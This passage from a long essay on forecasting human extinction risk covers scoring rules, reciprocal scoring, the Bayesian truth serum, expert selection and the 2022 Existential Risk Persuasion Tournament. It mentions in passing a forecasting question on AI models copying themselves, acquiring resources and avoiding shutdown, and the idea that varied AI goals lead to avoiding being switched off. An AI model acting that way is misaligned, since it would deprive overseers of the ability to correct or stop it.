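If an event failed to occur in any of 300 independent cases, that record would favour a probability of 0.1% per case over 1% by a factor of about 15. Someone who initially thought 1% was ten times as likely to be right as 0.1% would then slightly favour 0.1%. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be a single case, and would favour 0.1% over 1% by a factor of only 1.009.

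Some scholars want a scoring rule that punishes underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because underestimates are more dangerous. Karger and colleagues prefer to keep the rule proper and let policy-makers allow for the stakes afterwards. This seems right, since a lopsided rule would reward forecasters for exaggerating the risk, and readers would not know by how much they had exaggerated.

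### Rewards that nobody can collect

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if humans die out by 2100, and a trader puts the chance at 20%. She might pay up to 20 cents for a contract on any other event with these odds, but this one is worth nothing to her if she holds it to the end, because it pays only if she is dead. Anyone who sells it for a cent, meanwhile, keeps the cent. The price should therefore be close to zero even if every trader expects extinction. She might buy in the hope of selling later at a higher price, but then she would be betting on what other traders will pay.

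The long wait for a payout is a separate problem that affects all distant questions. At 3% interest, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about 11 cents today, so traders have little reason to tie up money correcting a wrong price.

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, people compete for points instead of money, but the incentive is similar. Users receive a score on an extinction question only if humanity survives. With a Brier score, where lower is better, that score would be *f*², where *f* is the forecast probability of extinction. A rule that is proper for other questions therefore rewards users for entering the lowest number the site accepts. Many users may care more about the question than about their points and answer honestly, but we can't tell from their scores which ones do.

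Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors are easier to score than forecasts of extinction. If a tenth of humanity died, most winning traders in a prediction market could still collect, provided that the exchange and the currency survived too.

### Predicting other forecasters

Organisers can immediately measure intersubjective accuracy, which is how well a person predicts the estimates that others will give. Karger and colleagues call such measures a silver standard, with accuracy about real outcomes as the gold standard.

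In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to score forecasts on questions that nobody can resolve. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records and split them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. The organisers can pay her within days, even if the question is about 2100. The idea resembles a newspaper contest that John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

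The hope is that each forecaster expects the others to work hard at finding the truth and so does the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, describes the most accurate answer as the game's Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they have to coordinate without talking.

People rewarded for giving the same answer could also agree on one that isn't their best estimate. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all name the same death toll from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once the others have settled on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer. Only 500 million remains stable if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the modelling, and if everyone who does it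 arrives at the same number. This last condition is doubtful for existential risk, where careful people's estimates have differed by orders of magnitude. Forecasters might find it easier to agree on a famous figure, such as Ord's one in six, than on the truth.

Suppose that a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 10% but expects the other team's median to be 2%. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 2%, because reporting 10% would add (0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.0064 to her expected squared error. If she also cares about the truth, she will compromise. Let α be the weight she gives to the truth and π the weight of the prize. Her best report is

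f = (α × 10% + π × 2%) / (α + π).

She reports 6% if the prize and the truth have equal weight, 4% if the prize has three times the weight of the truth, and 2.8% if it has nine times the weight.

Karger and colleagues use the same kind of weighted average in their formal model, but there it equals the forecaster's honest estimate. In the model, every forecaster receives an unbiased signal about the truth and assumes that the others do too, so her best guess of their average is her own estimate. If her estimate is 10%, she expects the others to average 10% too, and any weighted average of the two is 10%.

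The model therefore leaves out forecasters who think their colleagues are wrong, and its advice on prizes depends on this omission. In the model, bigger prizes lead to more effort and so to more accuracy. But if a forecaster believes the risk is 10% and expects others to report 2%, a bigger prize also moves her report further from her belief. If everyone on both teams is in her position, they will all report something close to 2%. They will score very well, and the organisers will see two independent teams agree on a number that nobody on either team believes.

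Organisers can reduce this problem by asking forecasters for both their own estimates and their predictions of other forecasters' estimates. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues suggest pairing each long-range question with a reciprocal one. A forecaster who puts the risk at 10% would then have that estimate on record, although she would not be rewarded for it.

### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

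Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021 they asked people recruited through Prolific for ten forecasts about 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained, in three randomly assigned groups. One group could win prizes for the best accuracy scores, and another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions. The control group was entered in a lottery that did not reward accuracy.

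The table shows the median error in each group, measured in standard deviations from the control group's mean. Lower is better.

| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error over all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Best guesses were as accurate under reciprocal scoring as under scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40), and both did better than no reward. When all five percentiles were counted, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring on outcomes (p = 0.03). This second measure sums the squared distance of each percentile from the truth, so it favours narrow ranges whether or not they are well calibrated. It therefore gives little information about how well either group would forecast unlikely extremes.

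The result supports reciprocal scoring as a way to make people try harder on ordinary questions, but it is weak evidence that the method works for questions about extinction. The forecasts looked less than four weeks ahead, no question concerned a rare event, and participants had good reason to trust the panel. The organisers had told them that superforecasters were very accurate and that the best way to win was to be accurate too. Few participants would have believed a probability was 10% while expecting the panel to say 2%.

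In the other study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many lives various policies would save if the government introduced them immediately. They recorded their forecasts in August 2020. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Their joint ranking partly agreed with later research, for instance in putting a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom. But the forecasters rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

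The forecasts of total deaths can be compared directly with official counts. For 2020 the median forecast was about 280,000, and the official count was almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the forecasters thought there was only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By the end of September the count was already close to 317,000. One bad miss doesn't prove poor calibration, since events with a 5% chance do happen. But it shows that successful forecasters can agree closely about policies while greatly underestimating the number of deaths.

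After the tournament, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes given answers that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Some thought the other team might be biased. Others used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong.

### Does it reward agreement?

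One objection to reciprocal scoring is that it pays people to agree, so two teams can win a prize for an error they share, while a person who notices the error loses money. The reply from Karger and colleagues depends mainly on recruiting people with excellent records. If both teams consist of such people, nobody has much reason to expect the others to be biased, and the best way to predict their forecasts is to look for the truth.

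They give a similar answer about private information. Suppose a forecaster has read an important article in an obscure language, and thinks that each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should use the article. They also recommend keeping teams anonymous to prevent collusion, and making contributions to team discussions visible to discourage laziness.

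These are good answers where track records are relevant. For extinction, the forecasters' records come from other kinds of question, and they may share a habit that worked well there, such as expecting things to stay roughly as they are. The calculation about the article also assumes independence. If all 50 people read the same English-language sources, the chance that they all miss it is closer to 90% than to 0.5%. In 2022, Karger and colleagues themselves warned that agreement between teams may come from shared misconceptions. They would trust an intersubjective measure only if it proves useful, for instance by reducing noise or predicting real events.

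In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people who more accurately predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. They may have understood the risks better, or they may only have known what their colleagues thought.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The economist and psychologist Dražen Prelec designed a scoring method that removes the reward for siding with the majority. In Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, each respondent picks one of several answers and also predicts what share of respondents will pick each. In its simplest version, respondent *r* receives

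Σₖ xₖʳ ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σₖ x̄ₖ ln(yₖʳ / x̄ₖ).

Here xₖʳ is 1 if she picked answer *k* and 0 otherwise, and yₖʳ is the share she predicted for it. The actual share is x̄ₖ, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first sum rewards her for picking an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second penalises her for predicting the shares badly, and is zero if she gets them exactly right.

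Suppose a survey asks whether the risk of extinction this century is below 5%. Thirty percent of respondents answer "5% or more", but the geometric mean of respondents' predictions for that share is only 15%. Everyone who chose that answer scores ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69. The other 70% answer "below 5%". The geometric mean of the predictions for their share is 84%, so they score ln(0.70/0.84), or about −0.18. A respondent who predicted that 10% would answer "5% or more" and 90% "below 5%" loses another 0.15 for the poor prediction.

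A forecaster can expect to score best by answering honestly, because her own opinion is evidence about what other people think. Someone who believes the risk is high usually expects more people to share that belief than someone who doesn't. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how common her answer is, which makes it the best one to give. Prelec showed that this holds even if she knows she is in the minority. The forecaster who believes 10% and expects the others to say 2% can therefore give 10% as her own answer and 2% as her prediction of theirs, and do well on both.

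The proof that a truth serum rewards honesty requires a large sample and a common prior, meaning that respondents would agree if they had all seen the same evidence. On extinction, much of the disagreement seems to be about the prior. The method also doesn't reward accuracy, so if everyone sincerely believes something false, it will elicit that belief more reliably than an ordinary survey would.

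### Near-term questions and early signs

Organisers can look for near-term events that have some connection with the distant one, instead of asking what others think. Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of questions about such events. Each event in a cluster should be closely related to the long-term risk but not to the other events, so that the cluster provides more information than any single event could.

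A conditional question makes the connection explicit. It asks for the probability of a catastrophe X if an early sign A appears, and again if it doesn't. A forecaster's answers should then satisfy

P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A).

Karger and colleagues define an evidence ratio to compare possible signs. It is the difference between the group's average forecasts with and without a sign, divided by the average spread of individual forecasts in the two cases plus a small constant. If forecasters average 12% with the sign and 2% without it, and the standard deviations are 4 and 2 percentage points, the ratio is about 3.3. The ratio should be about zero for an unrelated event, such as the Boston Red Sox winning baseball's World Series.

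A useful sign must also have a reasonable chance of appearing. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would change almost everyone's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction, but they put its prior probability below 1 in 100,000. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is far more likely but would change estimates only a little. They advise looking for events between these extremes.

A later project, which Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, shows how hard such events are to find. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI by 2100. The worried group put it at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. They considered many questions that would resolve by 2030 and said how each answer would change their estimates. Even the best question was expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

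One question was whether an independent body such as METR, which evaluates AI models, would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that this conclusion would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance of happening. The opposite result, which they thought almost certain, should lower their estimate only to about 0.09% by the formula above, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

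Forecasters' answers to conditional questions about a policy can also be misleading about its effect. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a forecaster may predict more deaths if the government makes masks compulsory, even though she thinks that masks save lives, because governments are more likely to act when an epidemic is severe. In their COVID-19 study, they therefore asked what would happen if each policy began immediately with everything else unchanged. That question is about the policy's effect, but nobody will ever see the answer for a policy that the government doesn't introduce.

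Conditional questions about extinction also leave the most important part, P(X | A), unscored. Most of the disagreement about the distant future may be about this probability. By 2030, organisers will know whether A happened and who predicted it, but not whether anybody was right about P(X | A).

### From next year to next century

Short-term accuracy would support trust in a forecast about 2100 only if the short-term questions tested small probabilities, which requires hundreds or thousands of questions about rare events. Forecasters would also have to remain skilled over longer horizons. Researchers could partly check this by using old forecasts on ordinary subjects to see whether the people who were most accurate about the next year were also most accurate about the next twenty.

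Nobody knows how quickly accuracy fades. In 2022, Karger and colleagues guessed that accuracy after *t* years is the initial accuracy multiplied by *d* to the power √*t*. They set *d* at 0.75 for ordinary scoring and 0.9 for reciprocal scoring, so after 75 years forecasters would keep about 8% of their initial accuracy under ordinary scoring and 40% under reciprocal scoring. They assumed a slower decline under reciprocal scoring because people who expect quick feedback should forecast more carefully. But that feedback is about other forecasters, so people could become more careful without learning anything about the distant future.

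Good scores on short-term questions support a forecast of extinction only if the habits that produce them also suit the distant question. Most things change little in most years, so a forecaster who expects continuity will do well in tournaments. She may be right about the century too. But if the danger comes from a new technology or a rare breakdown, the same habit would give her excellent scores until the catastrophe, even if it made her underestimate the risk. Seed questions in Cooke's model have the same weakness.

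Karger and colleagues suggest that policy-makers may not need century-long forecasts. They cite economic models by Millner and Heyen in which short-range forecasts can replace long-range ones with acceptable losses, provided that decision-makers can change course as new information arrives. On this view, survival is a series of five- to ten-year problems, and forecasters need only be reliable over those periods. This works for dangers that give a few years' warning and that people can stop within that time, but not for dangers that people must begin to prevent decades before the first signs appear.

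## Who counts as an expert on an event that has never happened?

Organisers can't choose forecasters of human extinction by their record on past extinctions, so they usually turn to one of four groups. Hazard scientists, such as virologists and volcanologists, study a particular source of danger. Existential-risk researchers study many dangers together, often at institutes founded for the purpose. Superforecasters have good records on short-term questions. Engineers build the technology that might cause a catastrophe, and for AI this group includes most machine learning researchers. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have proposed several tests of expertise, and none of the four groups passes all of them.

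### Knowing the answer and knowing the arguments

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguished between being an expert and having a reputation as one. He defined a real expert as someone who holds more true beliefs about a subject, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. An expert must also know a good deal in absolute terms, because avoiding a few popular errors isn't enough, and must be able to use that knowledge to answer new questions.

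Nobody knows which beliefs about the probability of extinction are true, so experts on the subject can be identified only by reputation. Gideon Futerman, who works on existential risk, is unsure whether it makes sense to call anyone in the field an expert, because the events have not occurred and it is unclear to him what experience could have given someone expertise in them.

Expertise on an event doesn't always require direct experience of it. Astronomers know roughly how the Sun will end because they can observe similar stars at every stage of their lives. But nobody has observed another technological civilisation, so existential-risk researchers can't claim expertise on the same basis.

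Researchers who study extinction risk can claim a more modest kind of expertise. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, which its researchers most want to answer, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and arguments. Someone who has read every published estimate of extinction risk, and can explain what is wrong with each, is an expert on the secondary questions even if her own estimate is no better than a layperson's. *Experts*, a later overview of the debate, notes that Goldman calls knowledge of a field's literature "weak expertise". It also describes a newer definition, on which an expert is someone who can help laypeople understand things. Under that definition, a researcher who shows readers that a famous estimate is a guess would count as an expert.

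This answers only part of Futerman's doubt, because a request for a probability is a primary question. Existential-risk researchers also don't always do well on the secondary questions. For example, they widely cite Decker's estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, although Beard and colleagues report that it is higher than most others and that volcanologists often see it as pessimistic.

### Choosing between people who disagree

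Goldman mainly considers a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and can't judge the subject herself. He compares her to a juror hearing two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out who was at the scene and who has good eyesight. For experts, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side presents, the agreement of other experts, qualified people's assessments of each expert's competence (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

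Arguments are of limited help to a layperson because she often can't follow them. She can notice whether one side answers the other's objections, but this favours people who are used to debate. It gives existential-risk researchers, who argue about extinction as part of their job, an advantage over a virologist who may never have had to defend her view of it.

The agreement of other experts counts only if they would have disagreed with a mistake. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H, and that Y agrees. The weight of Y's agreement is the ratio

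P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is false).

If Y checks X's work, and would agree 90% of the time when X is right but only 30% when X is wrong, the ratio is 3 and Y's agreement triples the odds of H. If Y would agree with X whether or not X is right, the ratio is 1 and the agreement leaves the odds unchanged. *Expert Disagreement* (2017), a column on risk communication, claims that even experts' opinions are mostly second-hand, because many experts have not read the key studies and repeat what colleagues say about them. In a field as small as existential risk, ten researchers who agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

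Hazard scientists and engineers have the best credentials, but their degrees certify knowledge of viruses or algorithms. No comparable qualification shows that a person can estimate the probability of extinction, so organisers have to decide for themselves whom to call an expert. For the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), two analysts independently sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the 14 participants classified as experts on biological risk included eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors and one professor. These categories overlap, and the organisers' own report counts 12 experts rather than 14. Six specialised in health security and only one in synthetic biology. They may have forecast as well as senior virologists would have,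 but anyone who quotes them as "biorisk experts" should know their backgrounds.

Track records are the strongest evidence on Goldman's list. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but she can look up on the day and see whether it happens. Superforecasters have the best records of this kind, though on subjects other than existential risk.

Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can use such evidence to choose between experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that judging the experts instead of the issue will not reliably take people from doubt to a better justified judgement. This seems right for extinction if the layperson hopes to find the one person to believe. But she can still use Goldman's evidence to discard some estimates, such as those that merely repeat someone else's.

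### Practice, feedback and fluency

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, published a paper agreeing on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with good feedback. Chess masters and experienced firefighters meet these conditions, but people who pick individual stocks or make long-term political forecasts do not, however confident they feel.

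Members of all four groups get feedback on something, but not on extinction:

| Group | Regular feedback on | Little or no feedback on |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard scientists | Ordinary outbreaks, eruptions and storms | Disasters far larger than any on record |
| Existential-risk researchers | The quality of their arguments | The accuracy of their probabilities |
| Superforecasters | Questions that resolve within a few years | Very small probabilities and distant events |
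| Engineers | Whether their systems work | What their systems will do to society |

Hazard scientists come closest, but the regularities in their subjects may not extend far. Discussing the Omicron variant of COVID-19, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm said that modelling more than 30 days ahead was "largely based on pixie dust", according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* gives a slightly better impression. In five surveys between March and May 2020, experts' central predictions for reported American deaths by the end of the year ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000. A contemporary count reached 336,802, which was above all of these predictions but within all five of the experts' 90% ranges. Those ranges were extremely wide, with one reaching 1.7 million. The experts had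 regular feedback on a disease that was already spreading, and they learned from it mainly how uncertain they should be.

Rarer hazards offer even less to learn from. Beard and colleagues quote a researcher named Love, who compared his estimate of the probability of a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 with a colleague's. He could conclude only that the probability lies "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Near misses provide some feedback, and Gordon Woo has argued that analysts should study how those events could have turned out worse.

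Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. A person doesn't need trained intuition to estimate a probability if she calculates it explicitly with good data for each step. But most estimates of extinction risk include at least one step without such data, and the estimator usually relies on intuition for that step.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans instead asked whether a person can take part in a field. They distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work as practitioners do without being able to do it. Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves. When he and a physicist answered technical questions, other specialists could not reliably tell which was the physicist.

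Virologists and machine learning engineers each have contributory expertise on one possible source of catastrophe. Existential-risk researchers can hope for interactional expertise on several, which would help them notice when, for example, a volcanologist and an agronomist mean different things by a "severe" winter. On Collins and Evans's account, interactional expertise requires long conversation with practitioners as well as reading, and a researcher who covers six hazards has less time for each. Superforecasters often prepare by reading published work, so most would fall short of interactional expertise too.

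### Judging outside one's field

People who are competent in one field often pass judgement on questions in another where they are not, a practice the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne named "epistemic trespassing" in 2019. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C on poor evidence. Ballantyne also observed that many questions need evidence and skills from several fields, which makes trespassing hard to avoid.

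Estimating the probability of human extinction requires judgements about more than one field. A virologist has to make assumptions about governments and food supplies, an AI engineer has to guess what armies and companies will do, and a philosopher has to take a view on viruses. This problem applies less to superforecasters, who offer a general skill at weighing evidence instead of knowledge of the subject.

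*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Another group of respondents, asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, gave a 50% date of 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. The questions also differed in other ways, and Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. They warn that the respondents are experts in AI research with no known skill at forecasting, but still consider them among the best placed to make an educated guess.

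It can be hard to tell when specialists are making judgements outside their field. David Manheim's infectious-disease experts at first rejected the idea that a natural disease could kill a billion people, a judgement that involved several questions at once. Their training covered how contagious and deadly a pathogen can be, but prepared them much less well to predict how governments would act and whether hospitals would keep working. One of them later argued that public health measures would always stop such a disease in time, which is a prediction about institutions rather than biology.

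Their first reaction may still have contained real knowledge, such as biological limits they struggled to put into words. But none of them would speak on the record.

Other specialists have imagined such a disaster in public. Business Insider's *A leading medical institution created a simulation* describes a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security exercise in which a moderately contagious and moderately lethal virus killed 150 million people in 20 months. The scenario's creator thought the toll could reach 900 million without a vaccine. This doesn't refute Manheim's experts, because the fictional virus was engineered and a scenario doesn't show how likely an event is.

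Which specialists are worth asking about a pandemic depends on whether the disease is natural or engineered. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites Ord's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which are 0.01% for natural pandemics and 3% for engineered ones. If he is even roughly right, nearly all of the existential risk from pandemics depends on laboratory safety and on what malicious people try to do, and doctors who treat infections have no special knowledge of either.

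### Who can join the components?

Futerman doubts expertise on existential catastrophe as a whole, but experts on its parts may still have something to contribute. Virologists know about pathogens, military analysts about arsenals and engineers about machine learning, and the probability of a catastrophe depends on the probabilities of its parts.

An expert on one part of a catastrophe can set an upper limit on its probability without knowing anything about the other parts. If the catastrophe requires event A and then event B, its probability can't exceed that of A. In the second model of *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, A is a pandemic that starts with research on dangerous pathogens, and B is that pandemic ending humanity. The yearly risk by this route therefore can't be higher than the yearly chance of such a pandemic.

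The limit is often too loose to be useful. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the chance of the pandemic at between 0.016% and 0.8% a year. If these rates stayed constant for a century, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be between about 1.6% and 55%. Someone who thinks extinction by this route is nearly impossible and someone who thinks it is fairly likely could both accept these figures, because they disagree about how likely such a pandemic is to cause extinction.

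The yearly figures also draw on less expertise in their later steps. Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from a detailed report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of American research at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled it because Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious as accidents. They then multiplied by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the relevant research. Biosafety specialists could check the first number. The doubling depends on the intentions of people who might misuse a pathogen, and the factor of four is right only if foreign laboratories are about as safe as American ones. The final step, from pandemic to existential catastrophe, was only a guess.

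Beard and colleagues say that a global catastrophe usually combines an initial event, a collapse of social or economic systems that spreads the damage, and a failure to take adequate precautions. Most hazard science concerns the initial event. Economists, historians and ecologists study parts of the collapse, but none of them has seen a modern global economy fail completely.

Risk analysts specialise in combining the probabilities of separate events to estimate the chance of a disaster. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as the melting of a reactor core, and works back through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. An event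 tree starts from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and works forward through the success or failure of each safety system. Analysts give every branch a probability and then combine these probabilities.

Risk analysts have expertise in combining the probabilities of component failures, but their method assumes that they can list the ways a system may fail. This is easier for a reactor, because engineers designed it and have drawings of every valve, than for the world economy, which nobody has drawings of. Jackson and colleagues think the method fits AI systems poorly for a similar reason, since these systems operate in open-ended settings and people can't easily inspect how they reach decisions. Any list of scenarios for such a system is likely to be incomplete. Each component's probability sets an upper bound on the probability of its own route to failure, but adding up the routes on the list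 gives only a lower bound on the total risk, even if analysts estimate each one correctly.

A team can combine knowledge that no one person has. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how that risk would change if language models reached certain levels of ability. The question suits such a group because specialists in biology can judge whether help from a model would matter, and forecasters can judge how often people attempt such attacks. However, the threshold of 100,000 deaths is far below extinction. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues noted that some well-calibrated forecasters could do as well as specialists on certain estimates,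 but they were less sure about highly technical questions, such as how much a language model helps at one step of a cyberattack.

So the reply to Futerman works best for the early steps of a causal chain. Component experts can say which pathogens, weapons or AI abilities are plausible, and an estimate that contradicts them without a good reason deserves little weight. These experts have much less authority over the later steps, which determine whether a terrible disaster ends in extinction.

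### Who becomes an expert, and who answers

People who find a danger alarming are more likely to study it. Those who find the arguments unconvincing usually work on something else, so an average of specialists' estimates leaves out most sceptics. But someone who expects AI to kill everybody may refuse to build it, which would make AI engineers as a group more optimistic than equally well-informed people elsewhere.

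The Persuasion Tournament's experts came from an unusual population. The organisers advertised through university departments and company laboratories, and through blogs, Twitter and organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and existential risk is a major concern of that movement. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. Selection is therefore a plausible reason for the experts' high estimates, but these figures don't measure how large its effect was.

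A survey by Grace and colleagues gives a rough indication of the size of the selection effect. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Selection could explain the gap, but so could learning, since people who study a real danger ought to become more worried. Grace and colleagues decline to choose between these explanations. Even if selection explained the whole gap, it would have raised the median by a factor of less than two. But the survey covered only AI researchers, and people outside the field may differ from them by much more.

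In a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such concepts. Their unfamiliarity weakens their claim to be experts on the secondary questions, but people may also ignore a literature because they have seen enough of it to think it mistaken.

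Low response rates are a separate problem. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and 38% of those gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The true share among all the researchers would be about 6% if none of the other 85% shared that view, and about 91% if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but even a moderate difference in response rates would matter. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be 23%, and if they were half as likely, it would be 55%.

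Grace and colleagues described the subject only vaguely in their invitations, so that interest in AI risk would not decide who took part. They also offered participants 50 dollars, after a pilot in which payment substantially raised the response rate. They then looked for signs of response bias and found none that would change the results much. This makes a very large distortion less likely, but such checks can only use what is known about the people who didn't answer, which doesn't include their opinions on extinction.

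Concern for their reputations can keep people from giving either high or low estimates of risk. Manheim's experts feared for their reputations if they seemed to take the possibility of a billion deaths seriously. In a community where concern about extinction is normal, people may instead be embarrassed to give a very low estimate.

### Employers and funders

*Expert Disagreement* lists money, ideology, peer pressure and the wish to be consistent among the things that bias experts, and advises anyone who wants to persuade sceptics to find an expert whose biases would push against the claim. On this advice, an engineer who calls her own company's product dangerous is more credible than a campaigner who says the same. But even when the engineer has an obvious financial interest in the company, the direction of her bias is unclear. Talk of danger may invite regulation, which costs the company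 money, or it may advertise how powerful the product is.

In the 2023 survey, researchers in industry and in academia both gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. If employers strongly influenced their staff's answers, the two medians would probably differ. But the comparison is crude, because "industry" includes many firms that don't build the most advanced systems, and academics in AI also depend on the field's success for their grants and students.

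Hazard scientists have interests too, since high estimates can bring money to their subject. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* discusses a 2022 comment in *Nature* that called for about 20 billion dollars a year to stop diseases passing from animals to people. The comment cited a paper by Bernstein and colleagues that put average deaths from such outbreaks at 3.3 million a year, and Bernstein also co-wrote the comment. Including the 1918 influenza raises that average almost tenfold. This doesn't show bad faith, since scientists who believe a threat is large will naturally both publish high figures and ask for money to reduce it. But a reader who takes the figure from the appeal for funds should check how much of it comes from the 1918 influenza.

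Jackson and colleagues recommend that no organisation should both provide services to an AI developer and later audit it. Some participants in their workshop wanted developers to produce a first risk model, which outsiders would then challenge with their own information. The recommended rule would remove one financial conflict of interest, but auditors could still have others. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much work on reducing risks from AI, also funded the survey by Grace and colleagues. The team registered its analysis in advance, and a funder's concern about AI doesn't make a survey wrong, but sceptics would have more reason to trust the result if someone with no stake in it had paid for a repeat.

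## What happens when domain experts and superforecasters estimate the same risks?

The fullest evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked domain experts and superforecasters the same questions and paid them to persuade each other. The experts gave higher estimates for almost every risk, and four months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Some of the short-term questions have since resolved, and the two groups were about equally accurate on those.

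### Who took part

Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters, applied for funding in the summer of 2021. Ord had published his estimates the year before, and COVID-19 had made pandemics a pressing concern. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock had looked for earlier surveys covering many risks at once and had found little beyond a conference survey that people had filled in quickly and a few think-tank reports.

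According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute calls people superforecasters if they meet one of two standards. Most were in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on the public website Good Judgment Open. Both used mostly geopolitical questions with short deadlines.

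The open call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked applicants to first answer some questions about their views on existential risk. 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, swaps these two numbers, but the tables in the same post include answers from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if there had been only 80.

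Each subject had few experts. About 30 people answered as AI experts, and Karger remembers around ten on nuclear war. Many experts also left early. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

### Four stages and three kinds of payment

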